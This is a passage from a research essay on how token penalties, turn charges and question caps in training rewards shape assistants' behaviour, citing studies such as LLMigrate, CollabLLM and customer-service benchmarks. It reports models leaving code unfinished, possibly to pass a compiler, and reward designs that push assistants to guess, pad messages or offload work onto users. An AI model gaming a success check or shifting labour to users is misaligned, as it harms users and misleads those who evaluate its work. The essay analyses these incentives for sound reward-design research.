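Models left work unfinished long before anyone had tested this explanation. In *LLMigrate*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to translate parts of the Linux operating system from the programming language C into Rust. They counted a translation as "lazy" if it skipped or replaced a substantial block of code, sometimes with only a brief comment. GPT-4o's translations were lazy in 1.67 percent of cases for segments under 200 lines and in 47.4 percent for segments of about 700 lines.

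When GPT-4o translated a whole file-system module at once, programmers had to make a huge number of changes to the result. The remedy was to translate one function at a time, give the model up to three attempts to repair code that wouldn't compile, and then fall back on an older rule-based translator. Programmers then had to modify less than 15 percent of the code. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may leave code out to get past Rust's strict compiler, so a success term that checked only for compilation might have rewarded the omissions.

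Prose shows a similar pattern. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gave 26 models writing tasks with target lengths from 16 to 8,192 words. Above 4,096 words, models stopped early or refused the task far more often, and at 8,192 words they did so in more than 10 percent of responses, averaged across models. Miscounting may be part of the cause, since some models, when asked to report their own word counts, fell short of long targets while reporting more words than they had written. A base model, which hasn't had the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, also refused tasks, so this training can't be the only cause of the refusals.

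Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o and a DeepSeek model with only three prompts. GPT-4o gave five challenges in AI alignment when asked for at least eight, and wrote 326 words when asked for a 1,000-word essay. It wrote 988 words when it was also told to be exhaustive and a setting was changed to make its wording more random, so it was able to produce the length. Ma and Liu suggest that training may have penalized long answers, but they didn't test this.

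Models also leave skeletons in code for at least one quite different reason: the file looks like a programming exercise. *Solution or Skeleton?* (Zhang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studied 24 open models that complete a function from its opening lines. In programming courses, those lines are often followed by a comment such as "Your code here" where the solution belongs. When the file contained one other function left blank with such a placeholder, 20 of the 24 models left the new function blank on at least 96 percent of tasks, usually by copying the same placeholder. A heading that made the file look like homework also raised the median rate to 62 percent, from 18 percent under a heading for reference solutions.

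In three models studied closely, the ability to solve a task explained only 8 to 15 percent of the variation in how strongly the model favored a placeholder. This preference disappeared when models answered freely in a chat format, so it matters more for code editors than for conversations.

None of these results shows that a token penalty causes offloading. The developers of the commercial models haven't published their full training rewards, so outsiders can't rule a penalty out, but the known causes can produce plenty of gaps without one. These gaps are better treated as a baseline. If they increased when a developer added a token penalty and changed nothing else, that would be evidence that the penalty causes offloading.

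### A length limit in Claude Code

The best-documented case from a commercial product involved an instruction, not a training penalty. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change that Anthropic made to Claude Code, its coding agent, in April 2026. A new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to write at length, so Anthropic, among other measures, added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words, unless the task needed more detail.

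Several weeks of internal testing showed no regression, and Anthropic released the change on April 16. It later ran broader evaluations, removing lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3 percent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reversed the change on April 20 and concluded that the limit, combined with other prompt changes, had hurt coding quality.

The case shows that a limit on visible text can make the work itself worse, even with an exception for tasks that need more detail, and that a developer's usual tests can miss the damage for weeks. Damage from a token penalty could go unnoticed in the same way. But the training reward didn't change, so the case can't show what a model learns when training rewards brevity. Anthropic also didn't measure how much work was left to users. A lower score on a coding evaluation suggests worse work, but users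 may have spent time repairing it, given up, or never noticed.

User complaints don't settle the question either, because they began in early March, well before the limit, and Anthropic traced the wider problem to two other changes as well. One lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten delays. In internal tests this reduced quality only slightly on most tasks, but Anthropic reversed it after users said they would rather have the higher setting by default and choose less reasoning for simple tasks. Those users were willing to wait longer for better work, and a charge on hidden tokens alone would not account for that preference.

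### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained an assistant with a charge on only its own tokens and then measured how much work the user did. The argument that such a charge shifts work to the user therefore rests on the incentives, and the size of the effect is unknown.

Several studies come close to testing whether penalizing only assistant tokens leaves more work to the user. Wu and colleagues compared rewards with and without an efficiency term, but they measured document quality, token counts and interactivity, not users' work outside the chat. *CollabSciReM* (2026), which trains models for scientific conversations, includes a user study with a version trained without a token penalty. That version also lacked other parts of the full reward, so the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

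Zeng and colleagues provide the most useful numbers, because they count the user's messages separately from the assistant's. However, their charge covers both sides, and they only add or remove it as a whole. In math, among versions trained without the prediction objective, adding the charge halved the assistant's visible text from 581 to 290 tokens per conversation. In conversations where the user replied at least once, the user's text also fell, from 106 tokens to 86, and the share of problems solved barely changed. So a large cut in the assistant's output doesn't have to increase the user's typing when training charges for both. The experiment doesn't test whether typing would have risen under a charge on the assistant alone.

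The same study also shows why such an experiment would have to follow users after the chat ends. A simpler assistant, trained with the same two-sided reward but without the routine for drafting and revising, ended its coding conversations after its first program even when that program failed at least one test. In those cases the average score stayed at 30 out of 100, and a real user would still have had to fix the program. Zeng and colleagues left this assistant out of their comparison of user effort because its counts were low as a result of conversations ending too early.

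A direct test would train the same model with no charge, with a charge on assistant tokens only, and with a charge on both sides, then measure people's total working time with each version, including work in other programs. If the assistant-only charge shortened replies without increasing working time, the shorter replies would be a real saving. If the added working time outweighed the gains in success and computing, the charge would have offloaded work onto users. Grading only the assistant's own work in half of the runs would show how much offloading a stricter success term prevents, and whether the assistant asks more questions instead.

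## Charging only for user turns: guessing instead of asking

A penalty on user turns applies even when the user is answering a question the assistant needed to ask. The assistant can avoid the penalty by guessing the most likely meaning of the request and going ahead, as it did in the script example, where guessing beat asking.

Developers penalized turns well before large language models. In *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021) trained a system for hotel searches and similar tasks by having it talk to a simulated user. One of their reward schemes rewarded success at the end of the conversation, which they call common practice, and applied a small penalty at each turn "to discourage lengthy dialogues". The penalty probably made sense for such a system. Its replies were short, so the number of turns fairly measured how long the user spent, and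 it could hardly find the right hotel without learning which area the user wanted.

Tseng and colleagues also tried scoring each turn separately, rewarding the system whenever it asked about a new detail, found a match or answered the user's questions correctly. The success rate in simulated conversations was slightly higher with this reward, at 73.0 percent against 71.6 percent. The two rewards differ in too many ways for this comparison to show whether the turn penalty had suppressed useful questions. The per-turn reward also encourages unnecessary questions, because it rewards any new question whether or not the answer matters.

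### When a question is worth its price

The earlier asking rule compares a gain with the cost of a question. Decision theorists call that gain the value of information, an idea that Dong and colleagues take from a 1961 book by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer.

Let b(θ) be the probability that the user means θ, and let U(θ, a) be the value of taking action a if they do. An assistant that acts now can expect

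V(b) = maxₐ Σ b(θ)·U(θ, a)

where the sum runs over everything the user might mean. If it asks first and the user gives answer y, its probabilities change to b_y, and it can then expect V(b_y). Since it doesn't know in advance which answer it will get, it has to weight each one by its probability:

value of information = Σ P(y)·V(b_y) − V(b)

The assistant should ask a question if the value of knowing the answer outweighs the burden of asking. If every possible answer would lead to the same action, knowing the answer has no value, however uncertain the assistant is about it.

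Suppose that on a Wednesday a user tells an assistant to move a meeting to "next Friday" and notify the team. The assistant thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the user means Friday of next week and a 30 percent chance that they mean the day after tomorrow. Moving the meeting to the right day is worth 1 and to the wrong day 0. If the assistant acts without asking, it chooses the later date and has an expected value of 0.7. If it first asks "This week or next?", it will get the date right either way, which raises the expected value by 0.3 to 1.

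With two interpretations and an answer that settles the matter, the formula reduces to

value of information = (1 − p)·L

where p is the probability of the likelier interpretation and L is the loss from acting on the wrong one. If the question costs c, the assistant should go ahead without asking only when p is above 1 − c/L. Say the user needs half a minute to read and answer it. At the earlier figure of 0.02 per minute, c is 0.01, so the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99 percent sure. But if the user could undo a mistake with one click, L might be only 0.01, and then the question would never be worth asking.

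### How the charge produces guesses

Setting the charge for a user turn too high is the simplest way to cause premature guessing. At 0.1 per turn, ten times the value of the user's time in this example, the assistant gains by guessing whenever it is more than 90 percent sure. If it is 95 percent sure, guessing saves the user half a minute, worth 0.01, but loses 0.05 on average through mistakes. At 0.35 per turn, the assistant also stops asking about the meeting.

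But guessing can earn a higher reward than asking even when the charge for a question is exactly right. Suppose the user notices the wrong date and spends twelve minutes fixing it in the calendar, sending new invitations and replying to confused colleagues. The meeting ends up on the right day, so a success term that checks only the final result gives full credit. L is then zero in the reward, and any charge for the question makes asking score lower than guessing. Yet the repair costs the user 0.24 and is needed 30 percent of the time, for an average of 0.072, while the question costs 0.01.

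If the user instead tells the assistant about the mistake, the repair adds a user turn. The next table assumes that this repair also takes twelve minutes in total.

| After a wrong guess | Price per turn | Reward for asking | Reward for guessing | Real value of asking | Real value of guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The task fails | 0.01 | **0.99** | 0.70 | **0.99** | 0.70 |
| The task fails | 0.35 | 0.65 | **0.70** | **0.99** | 0.70 |
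| The user fixes it in the calendar | 0.01 | 0.99 | **1.00** | **0.99** | 0.93 |
| The user corrects it in one message | 0.01 | 0.99 | **0.997** | **0.99** | 0.93 |

The last row is perhaps the most surprising, because training still favors guessing even though the charge covers the correction. Asking always uses one user turn, while guessing uses user turns only when the guess is wrong. If one message is enough to correct a mistake, guessing uses fewer turns on average even when the assistant has no idea which Friday the user means. With a 30 percent chance of error, asking would use fewer turns only if a correction took more than about 3.3 messages. Counting turns gives the two-word answer "next week" the same weight as a message in the middle of a twelve-minute cleanup.

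Grading the assistant's work before the user repairs it would help here, as it does under a token charge. The wrong date would then count as a failure even if the user later fixed it. With a charge of 0.01 per user turn, asking would again score higher than guessing, but with a charge of 0.35 the change in grading wouldn't help.

### Estimating what an answer is worth

The rule needs numbers that an assistant doesn't have. Dong and colleagues get them from the language model during the conversation, without any training. The model first gives a probability for each thing the user might want. It is then given a few candidate questions, each with a fixed set of answers, such as yes or no. For each answer, the model predicts how likely it is and estimates the probabilities again as if the user had given it. A program then applies the rule to these estimates, with a fixed penalty per question.

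They tested this in four domains: identifying one of 100 animals, diagnosing one of 15 diseases from real conversations between doctors and patients, predicting which of three flights a traveler would prefer, and shopping online from requests with details such as size or color removed. The alternatives included never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. A developer must choose that number or threshold separately for each task and cost.

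Despite the rule's good overall record, its results at different question costs are uneven. These are the results for the animal and medical games combined, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025:

| Cost per question | Score with the rule | Score of the best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | **8.64** | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | **7.72** | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | **5.01** | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | **2.28** |
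| 0.20 | −0.96 | **0** (never asking) |

At the highest cost per question, the method did worse than an assistant that asked no questions. With accurate estimates this couldn't happen on average, because the rule allows a question only when its estimated value exceeds its cost. So unless the result is due to chance, the model overestimated the value of the answers. Dong and colleagues found that the model's confidence predicted its accuracy less well in medical diagnosis than in the animal game. Overestimating matters little when the cost per question is low, because a wasted question then loses almost nothing.

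### How people decide whether to ask

People also have to choose between guessing and asking. *Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments that tested whether they weigh uncertainty against the cost of acting. In the first, 125 people chose replies in scenarios such as a customer walking into a bar and asking, "What drinks do you have?" The bartender could list everything, list only the cocktails or only the soft drinks, or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied the length of the menu and how clear it was which kind of drink the customer preferred.

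When the menu was long, people asked more often if the preference was unclear. With a short menu, uncertainty made no reliable difference to how often they asked, and they were more likely to respond to it by listing everything.

Tsvilodub and colleagues explain this with expected regret, which is how much worse the bartender's best reply now is expected to be than the reply they could give with full knowledge. This equals the value of a perfect answer to the bartender's question. In their model, a list of the right kind of drink is worth 1, a list of the wrong kind is worth 0, and the full list is worth 1 minus the effort of giving it. They used people's choices to estimate that effort at 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one. With the short menu, giving the full list limits the regret to 0.11 however unsure the bartender is, so there's little reason to ask. With the long menu,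 the regret is about 0.32 when the preference is unclear, but only about 0.17 when the bartender can make a good guess.

The second experiment tested how 120 people would respond to instructions. In one scenario, a friend says "Get me a pot from the cabinet!" in a kitchen with one, two or three cabinets. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to open a particular cabinet, ask which one, or do something else. In the high-stakes scenarios, a mistake could mean, for example, breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

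A little uncertainty raised the rating for asking by about 20 points compared with none, but more uncertainty didn't raise it further. Serious mistakes raised it by only 4.5 points. Under the formula above, a question is worth ten times as much when a mistake is ten times as bad, so the ratings match the direction of the predicted effect much better than its size. Neither experiment varied the burden of asking, so they can't show how people would respond to a penalty on questions.

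### Training with a price on questions

There is direct evidence that a price on questions changes a trained assistant's behavior. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a small Google model on questions such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's team or the women's. The model could guess, give both answers, or ask one clarifying question. Its reward was

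reward = accuracy − α·(number of questions) − β·(words in the final answer)

with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. The prompt stated both prices, which varied from one conversation to the next, so a single model learned to respond to many different prices.

This kind of training can reward lucky guesses. If the simulated user happens to mean the men's team, an assistant that guesses the men's team scores higher than one that asks, even though the same guess might be wrong for the next user. Berant and colleagues therefore averaged each strategy's score over all the interpretations of a question before choosing which conversations to train the model on.

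After training, the model asked a question in 55 percent of conversations when α was 0, 43 percent when it was 2, and 18 percent when it was 20. If being asked a question is as bad for the user as losing 20 points of accuracy, this drop is an improvement. If it is only as bad as losing 2 points, most of the questions lost when α rose from 2 to 20 were probably worth asking.

If training charged only for user turns, the charge per word, β, would be zero, and the assistant could also avoid asking by answering every interpretation at length. In this experiment, the share of conversations with multiple answers rose from 9 percent at the highest charge per word to 29 percent at the lowest. Giving two answers works well for a question about basketball titles. When the answers are longer, it shifts work to the reader, and it isn't possible when the assistant has to act, such as moving a meeting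 to Friday when the user could mean either of two Fridays.

Telling a model the price of questions without training it on that price can have the wrong effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received the prices only in its instructions, went from asking questions in 24 percent of conversations to 50 percent as questions became more expensive.

Guessing can also occur without a turn charge. Khebour and Krishnaswamy (2026), in *When to Ask, When to Answer*, made a game from a dataset of shopping conversations, in which a customer might ask "What size is that jacket?" when several jackets are in view. A small open model that had no special training and wasn't told of any charge asked no clarifying question for 74 percent of the ambiguous requests. As with unfinished code, a developer would have to measure this baseline before blaming a turn charge for the guesses.

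In training, Khebour and Krishnaswamy gave the model 1 point for a correct answer and took away 1 for a wrong answer and 0.1 for each question, with a limit of three questions. The penalty for asking is small enough that, with two jackets left, a guess earns 0 on average, while a question that tells them apart leads to 0.9. After first learning to imitate an ideal player, the model asked the right number of questions in 98 percent of games. Further training with the reward made some versions worse. In one of five runs of a common method, the model stopped asking second questions and answered after one in 84 percent of the games that needed two or more.

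A likely cause is that the training method gives every step of a conversation the same credit, so it doesn't distinguish useful questions from wasted ones. The size of the charge can't explain the result, since those second questions were well worth 0.1. A different design, which trained only a small component to choose between asking and answering and left the model's writing unchanged, kept the full score. So even a well-set turn charge can lead to premature guessing if the training method is too crude.

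### Capping questions in customer service

A developer can also limit the number of questions directly. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested caps of one, two and three questions on eight language models in four customer-service domains: retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Simulated users started with a vague request and revealed details only when the agent asked. Exchanges that company policy required, such as checking the user's identity, didn't count toward the cap. Once an agent reached the cap, the system refused further questions and told it to proceed on its best judgment, which often means guessing.

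The study also scores how demanding each question is. A language model rates how easy the message is to read and answer, r, from 0 to 20, and how much the question was worth asking, v, from 0 to 10. A question scores high on v only if its answer is missing from the conversation, impossible to look up, needed for the task, and something the user can supply. The attention cost of a conversation adds up, over all its questions,

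1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)

so each question costs between 1 and 3 units. A question rated 16 for readability and 8 for value costs 1.4. Asking a customer to confirm their only order costs more than asking which replacement they would accept, though each takes one turn.

To check this measure, Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of transcripts without seeing the scores. In 60 pairs with equal numbers of questions, the annotators judged the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring 75 percent of the time, excluding ties. The value rating alone predicted their judgments almost as well, at 74 percent, while readability alone predicted 57 percent, not reliably better than chance. Pointless questions seem to bother people more than long ones, but readability differed little within most pairs, so the test could easily have missed an effect. The annotators were also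 reading other people's conversations, and the researchers had selected pairs with a clear gap in attention cost.

The table gives the average results, compared with agents that could ask freely. Reward is on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Cap | Attention cost saved | Reward points lost | Total reward kept | Reward from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 7.1 | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 4.0 | 92% | 71% |
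| Three questions | 36% | 2.8 | 94% | 80% |

The last two columns describe the same losses. Agents that could ask freely earned 49.4 points, and agents that couldn't ask at all earned 35.4. Asking therefore added 14 points, and limiting agents to one question removed about half of that gain. Those agents still kept 86 percent of the total reward, which sounds like a small loss mainly because most of that reward didn't depend on asking.

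The averages also hide large differences between domains. One question preserved 93 percent of the gain from asking in online shopping but only 20 to 35 percent in the other three domains, though the airline figure is very uncertain.

The savings probably overstate the reduction in user labor, because the attention cost counts only questions. If an agent guesses and exchanges a pair of shoes for the wrong size, the reward falls, but the time the customer spends returning them isn't counted. The study also applied its caps to models that were already trained, so it measures what agents lose when they can't ask, not what they would learn from a penalty during training.

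Zhang and colleagues also tried an adaptation of the value-of-information rule. It didn't reduce attention cost, and among the questions it approved, its estimates of their value didn't correlate with the judge's ratings. Given the same caps on three of the models, agents using the rule chose less valuable questions than agents without it and scored 4.6 points lower at equal attention cost. The adaptation measured how much an answer would reduce uncertainty, not how much it would improve the result, so this is weak evidence against the rule itself, though it suggests that a question's value is hard to estimate.

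### The case for limits

Despite these losses, there are good reasons to limit questions. People often turn to something else after handing a job to an assistant, so a ten-second question can take much more than ten seconds of their time. Many questions are also avoidable. The untrained model in the jacket game asked something in 52 percent of the cases that needed no question, usually whether it should add the item to the cart or help with anything else. In the customer-service study, about a fifth of the questions that capped agents asked scored 4 or less out of 10 for value.

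Later questions also tend to be worth less. An agent that could ask freely gained an average of 3.5 reward points per unit of user attention, but the questions it asked beyond a cap of three added only 1.8 per unit. A user who would give up two reward points to save one unit of attention is therefore better off with the cap.

Training with a limit on questions may improve the questions. *Pareto-Dominant Clarification* (2026) describes a coding assistant trained with a budget for the average number of questions per problem. With a budget of 0.75, it asked fewer questions than before training and solved 5.8 to 7.1 percent more problems on the first try. The gain remained at 7.1 percent in 490 cases where the assistant asked exactly one question both before and after training, so a change in the number of questions can't explain it. With a budget of 0.5, it solved about as many problems as before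 training, with about half the questions.

A cap limits how often an agent interrupts, but the agent still has to choose its questions well. Zhang and colleagues added a step called memory-guided review, in which a second call to the same model checks each question before the user sees it, using a record of everything the user has said and a summary of what the agent has found. This review can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it if the answer is already known or easy to look up.

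With the same caps, review with the memory lowered attention cost by another 13 percent and reward by 0.8 points. It removed 20 percent of the low-value questions but only 5 percent of the high-value ones. Review without the memory was much less useful because it removed both kinds alike. The full version adds about 15,000 tokens and eight seconds per session. A charge on everything the model generates would discourage using these hidden tokens to save the user's attention.

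Even a careful review can block a question the assistant needs to ask, leaving it to guess. In the shopping tasks, the reviewer often blocked questions about a customer's preferences because the product page listed the options, even though a list of waist sizes doesn't show which size the customer wears. When the researchers required a specific reason for each block, reward in those tasks rose from 40.0 to 45.2 points on three models.

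The argument from avoidable questions also has limits in shopping, where the larger problem for agents that could ask freely was failing to ask for what they needed. Each simulated customer had about seven requirements that the opening request left out, and these agents learned only 31 percent of them.

No single cap on questions suits every assistant. In the telecoms tasks, GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, asked an average of 5.7 questions when it could ask freely and scored 5.5 points higher than when it didn't ask. The much newer GPT-6 Astra asked an average of 1.6 and gained 31.9 points. Limiting GPT-6 Astra to one question instead of two lowered its score by 12.8 points. A tight limit does the least harm to assistants that ask badly, so a developer who sets one for an older model should test it again when the model improves.

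The effect of capping questions also depends on how much users volunteer. In a smaller test across retail, airlines and telecoms, a cap of two questions lowered GPT-4.1's reward from 48 to 39 points when simulated users volunteered little. When the simulated users followed the benchmarks' original instructions, the same cap halved GPT-4.1's attention cost and left its reward at 52.

### Several questions in one message

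An assistant can avoid extra turn charges without guessing by packing several questions into one message. The charge is the same whether the user answers one question or eleven.

Suppose training deducts 0.1 from the reward for each user turn, and the assistant has one question worth 0.3. Adding ten minor questions worth 0.005 each raises the reward by 0.05 in total, because the user still answers everything in a single turn. If each minor question takes the user half a minute to answer, the extra work is a loss of 0.10 to the user, which leaves the two parties worse off by 0.05 overall. The assistant has offloaded work onto the user, even though the charge was supposed to protect the user.

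Bundling can also be efficient, because one message asking for a customer's size, color and price limit interrupts the customer once instead of three times. This helps explain why a single question preserved so much of the gain in online shopping, where a message asked about two missing requirements on average.

Zhang and colleagues found that agents often put several questions in one message even without a limit, and did so somewhat more often under a tight one. When agents could ask freely, 52.5 percent of their messages asking the user questions contained more than one. With a cap of one message, 64.1 percent did. But the average number of questions per message rose only from about 1.9 to 2.1, so the cap cut individual questions by 68 percent, nearly as much as the 70 percent cut in messages.

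These agents knew about the cap from their instructions and hadn't trained against it, so the small increase doesn't show what training would produce. Over thousands of conversations, an assistant penalized only per turn would have a steady incentive to write longer messages. The attention cost would discourage some of this, because the judge marks down messages that ask for several things at once, but the deduction for being hard to read and answer can't exceed one unit per message. Khebour and Krishnaswamy's game prevents bundling by letting each question ask about only one feature of the item, which would be hard to enforce in an ordinary conversation.

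## One price for every token: the CollabLLM reward

A penalty on every token in the conversation, including those the user types, removes much of the gain from packing eleven questions into one message, because each extra question and answer adds to the penalty. CollabLLM, the training method that Wu and colleagues presented in 2025, includes this kind of penalty in its reward, at least in principle. The paper won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and later researchers have adapted the method.

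### Scoring a reply by what follows it

Ordinary training often rewards each reply on its own, so a user who wants an engaging article may get a good introduction and a good conclusion that don't fit together. The assistant could ask whether the conclusion should keep the introduction's tone. That question might lead to a better article, but it would score poorly because it contains no article text.

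CollabLLM scores a reply by the conversations it leads to. Let h be the conversation so far, m a possible reply, f the rest of the conversation and g the user's goal. The multiturn-aware reward is

MR(m | h, g) = average over f of R*(h + m + f | g)

where R* scores a whole conversation:

R* = task score − min(λ·TokenCount, 1) + interactivity

The task score is calculated by comparing the solution in the conversation with a reference or by running tests on it. Each token deducts λ (lambda) from the reward, up to a total of 1. A second language model judges interactivity and scores it from 0 to 1.

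The training program can't average over every possible continuation, so it samples a few. The assistant writes several candidate replies to the same message. For each candidate, the assistant and a user simulator continue the conversation three separate times, for up to two more turns each time. The program averages the scores and trains the assistant to prefer candidates with higher averages. The simulator, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, is instructed to start with vague requests, keep its own effort low and sometimes make mistakes.

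### Charging a reply for the turns it causes

Suppose a user asks for a program and leaves one detail unclear. The assistant can guess the detail and write the program in 400 tokens, and its guess is right 60 percent of the time. If the guess is wrong, the user types a 60-token correction and the assistant writes another 400 tokens. Or the assistant can ask a 40-token question, get a 20-token answer and then write the program. This example sets λ, the penalty per token, at 0.0005, the value Wu and colleagues used for coding, and leaves out the interactivity term.

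If the reward counts only the first reply, guessing earns 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.40 on average and asking the question earns −0.02. With look-ahead, a right guess earns 0.80 and a wrong one 0.57, averaging 0.71, while asking earns 0.77. Every conversation ends in success, so the difference comes entirely from tokens. The question adds 60 tokens each time, but a wrong guess adds 460. A penalty on user turns would have favored guessing.

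This works because a wrong program is long. In the earlier example of moving a meeting to "next Friday", however, a wrong answer is one short sentence. If confirmations and corrections take 15 tokens each, guessing uses 24 tokens on average and asking uses 22, including five for the question and two for the answer. The reward for asking is therefore higher by only 0.001, even though three guesses in ten leave the user with twelve minutes of cleanup. If a more polite question took five more tokens, guessing would earn the higher reward.

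Wu and colleagues describe a coding conversation in which look-ahead changed the ranking of two replies. The simulated user wanted a function that splits a text file into words. An ordinary model wrote one immediately, but it also converted the text to lowercase and removed common words without asking. The user objected, and the final version was still wrong. CollabLLM first asked about the user's preferences, and its function passed every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness preferred the ordinary model's first program to CollabLLM's questions. Both first replies scored zero on the task alone, and adding the token and interactivity terms put the questions slightly ahead. Their lead became large only when the reward included the next two or three turns.

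With a two-turn window, if the user discovers a mistake four turns later, the reply that caused it is not penalized for the repair. And if the assistant asks four questions in four messages, the window after the first question ends before any program exists, so the task score is zero. This discourages the question-by-question policy from the script example, but it would also discourage four separate questions that all mattered. The assistant can avoid the problem by asking all four in one message.

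### Whose tokens count

Wu and colleagues justify the penalty as a charge on tokens "that users read and write", and their formula applies the count to the whole conversation. Read that way, it penalizes the assistant's and the user's tokens equally. Their results, however, measure efficiency by the tokens the model generated. If training counted tokens the same way, the penalty applied only to what the assistant wrote.

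The public version of the method is verl's *Recipe* (2025), a set of training instructions for an open-source reinforcement learning library. It lists Shirley Wu among the people who implemented it and ran the experiments. Its math example gives accuracy and interactivity a weight of 1 each and "token_amount" a weight of −0.0001, a fifth of the penalty weight in the original math experiments. The documentation doesn't define whose tokens "token_amount" covers, and it mentions no cap. *CollabSciReM*, which builds on the same reward, defines its own penalty over all tokens in the session, including the user's.

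The ambiguity has little effect on the deduction because the assistant writes most of the text. In the programming example, when the guess is wrong, the user types 60 of the 860 tokens that follow the request. Leaving out the user's tokens lowers the deduction from 0.43 to 0.40.

A pooled count can therefore behave much like a penalty on assistant tokens alone. The script example used the same penalty, 0.5 per 1,000 tokens, and terse steps scored 0.82 while asking once scored 0.625. Counting the user's tokens too would put asking once ahead only if terse steps made the user type about 390 more tokens, or nearly 300 words, into the chat.

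CollabLLM's task score depends on whether the conversation contains a finished program, so the terse steps would lower it but the needless questions about column names would not. If an assistant asked all four questions in one message, it would still earn a higher reward than the assistant that asks only one, unless the user's answers added about 250 tokens.

### What one price implies for the user's time

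Measured per minute, the token penalty weighs the user's work unevenly. At the reading and typing speeds used earlier, a person reads about 320 tokens a minute and types about 53. With λ at 0.0005, a minute of reading adds 0.16 to the penalty and a minute of typing adds 0.027. Time spent thinking about what to type, or checking a timetable or fixing a spreadsheet outside the chat, adds nothing.

When every token counts the same, training can raise the reward by replacing six tokens of reading with two tokens of typing, even though the typing takes twice as long. Zeng and colleagues instead give turns, user text and assistant text separate weights.

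The token penalty can make a long answer score worse than a short one even when the long answer saves the user work. Suppose 1,500 tokens of instructions for installing and testing a program take five minutes to read and save an hour of trial and error. The penalty is 0.75 for the instructions and 0.15 for a 300-token outline. If the task score depends only on the program, the outline gets a reward 0.60 higher. A lower λ would shrink the difference but not reverse it, because the reward doesn't include the hour saved.

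*CollabSciReM*, which trained small Llama and Qwen models on scientific conversations using CollabLLM's reward, offers some evidence that the reward can cut useful content. On expert-level multiple-choice science questions, the Llama model's average answer fell from 1,644 to 479 tokens while accuracy rose from 22.6 to 30.0 percent. Much of the missing text therefore contributed nothing to picking the right option. But on problems that require applying a theorem, accuracy fell from 19.3 to 16.7 percent.

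The same researchers trained other versions with added rewards for justification, logic and novelty. A judge model comparing four-turn research conversations preferred these versions in all four model pairs, with a 65.3 percent win rate at matched response length. These versions also wrote much shorter answers than the untrained models. The models may therefore have learned brevity from the training conversations alone, so the loss of rigor can't be attributed to the token penalty alone.

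### Free text past the cap

Wu and colleagues cap the token deduction at 1 to balance it with the other scores. Without a cap, an assistant that solved the problem in a long conversation could score lower than one that gave up immediately. They set λ at 0.0001 for documents and 0.0005 for code and math, so the deduction stops growing at 10,000 tokens for documents and 2,000 for code and math.

Past that point, neither a 50-token reply nor a 2,000-token one increases the penalty. The corrections that follow a bad reply don't increase it either, which removes the main advantage of looking ahead. A user who has already read and typed 2,000 tokens is probably having trouble, and the penalty gives that user no further protection.

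In the math tests, the average conversation was long enough to reach the cap. The untrained model averaged 3,400 tokens per conversation, and even the most concise trained version averaged 2,370. The averages for code and documents stayed below their caps. Math conversations still became shorter after training, perhaps because the penalty applied in full to the early turns. A penalty that rises with the logarithm of length, like the one for the coding agent FrogNano, would increase with every additional token.

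### Results with simulated users

Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and tested it in conversations with a simulated user. The tasks came from 100 online articles, 600 coding problems and 200 competition math problems. They compared it with the same model before this training and with a "proactive" version told to ask questions and be concise. The table gives results for the version that continued training on pairs of better and worse replies while taking part in the simulations.

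| Task and measure | Untrained | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: overlap with the target text | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Documents: assistant tokens | 2,490 | 2,180 | 2,000 |
| Documents: interactivity | 46 | 62 | 92 |
| Code: tests passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Code: assistant tokens | 1,590 | 1,510 | 1,310 |
| Code: interactivity | 22 | 33.7 | 52 |
| Math: problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
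| Math: assistant tokens | 3,400 | 2,900 | 2,370 |
| Math: interactivity | 44 | 46 | 60 |

The absolute scores are out of date, since current models solve nearly all such math problems, but the comparison still has some value. The trained model did better on all three tasks while writing less, so shorter conversations didn't worsen the measured result. Some of the gaps are small, though. In math, its lead over the prompted model is eight problems in 200. The table also doesn't count the simulated user's words, so it can't show whether the extra questions made the user write more.

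A separate experiment on document writing compared versions trained to look one, two or three turns ahead with versions trained on rewards for the immediate reply alone. One of the immediate-reply versions used the same task, token and interactivity terms as the look-ahead versions. Looking ahead gave better documents, fewer tokens and higher interactivity, and two turns best balanced these gains against the computation needed for simulation. This is good evidence for look-ahead in document writing, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the token penalty, because no two versions differed only in that term.

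### Whether the judge pays for needless questions

The interactivity score could easily affect the reward more than the token penalty does. With the penalty used for documents, the trained model's shorter conversations add about 0.05 to the reward compared with the untrained model, its better documents add another 0.05, and the rise in interactivity from 46 to 92 adds 0.46. In code, the corresponding gains are 0.14 for tokens, 0.04 for tests passed and 0.30 for interactivity. These figures assume that interactivity was scored on the same scale in training as in evaluation.

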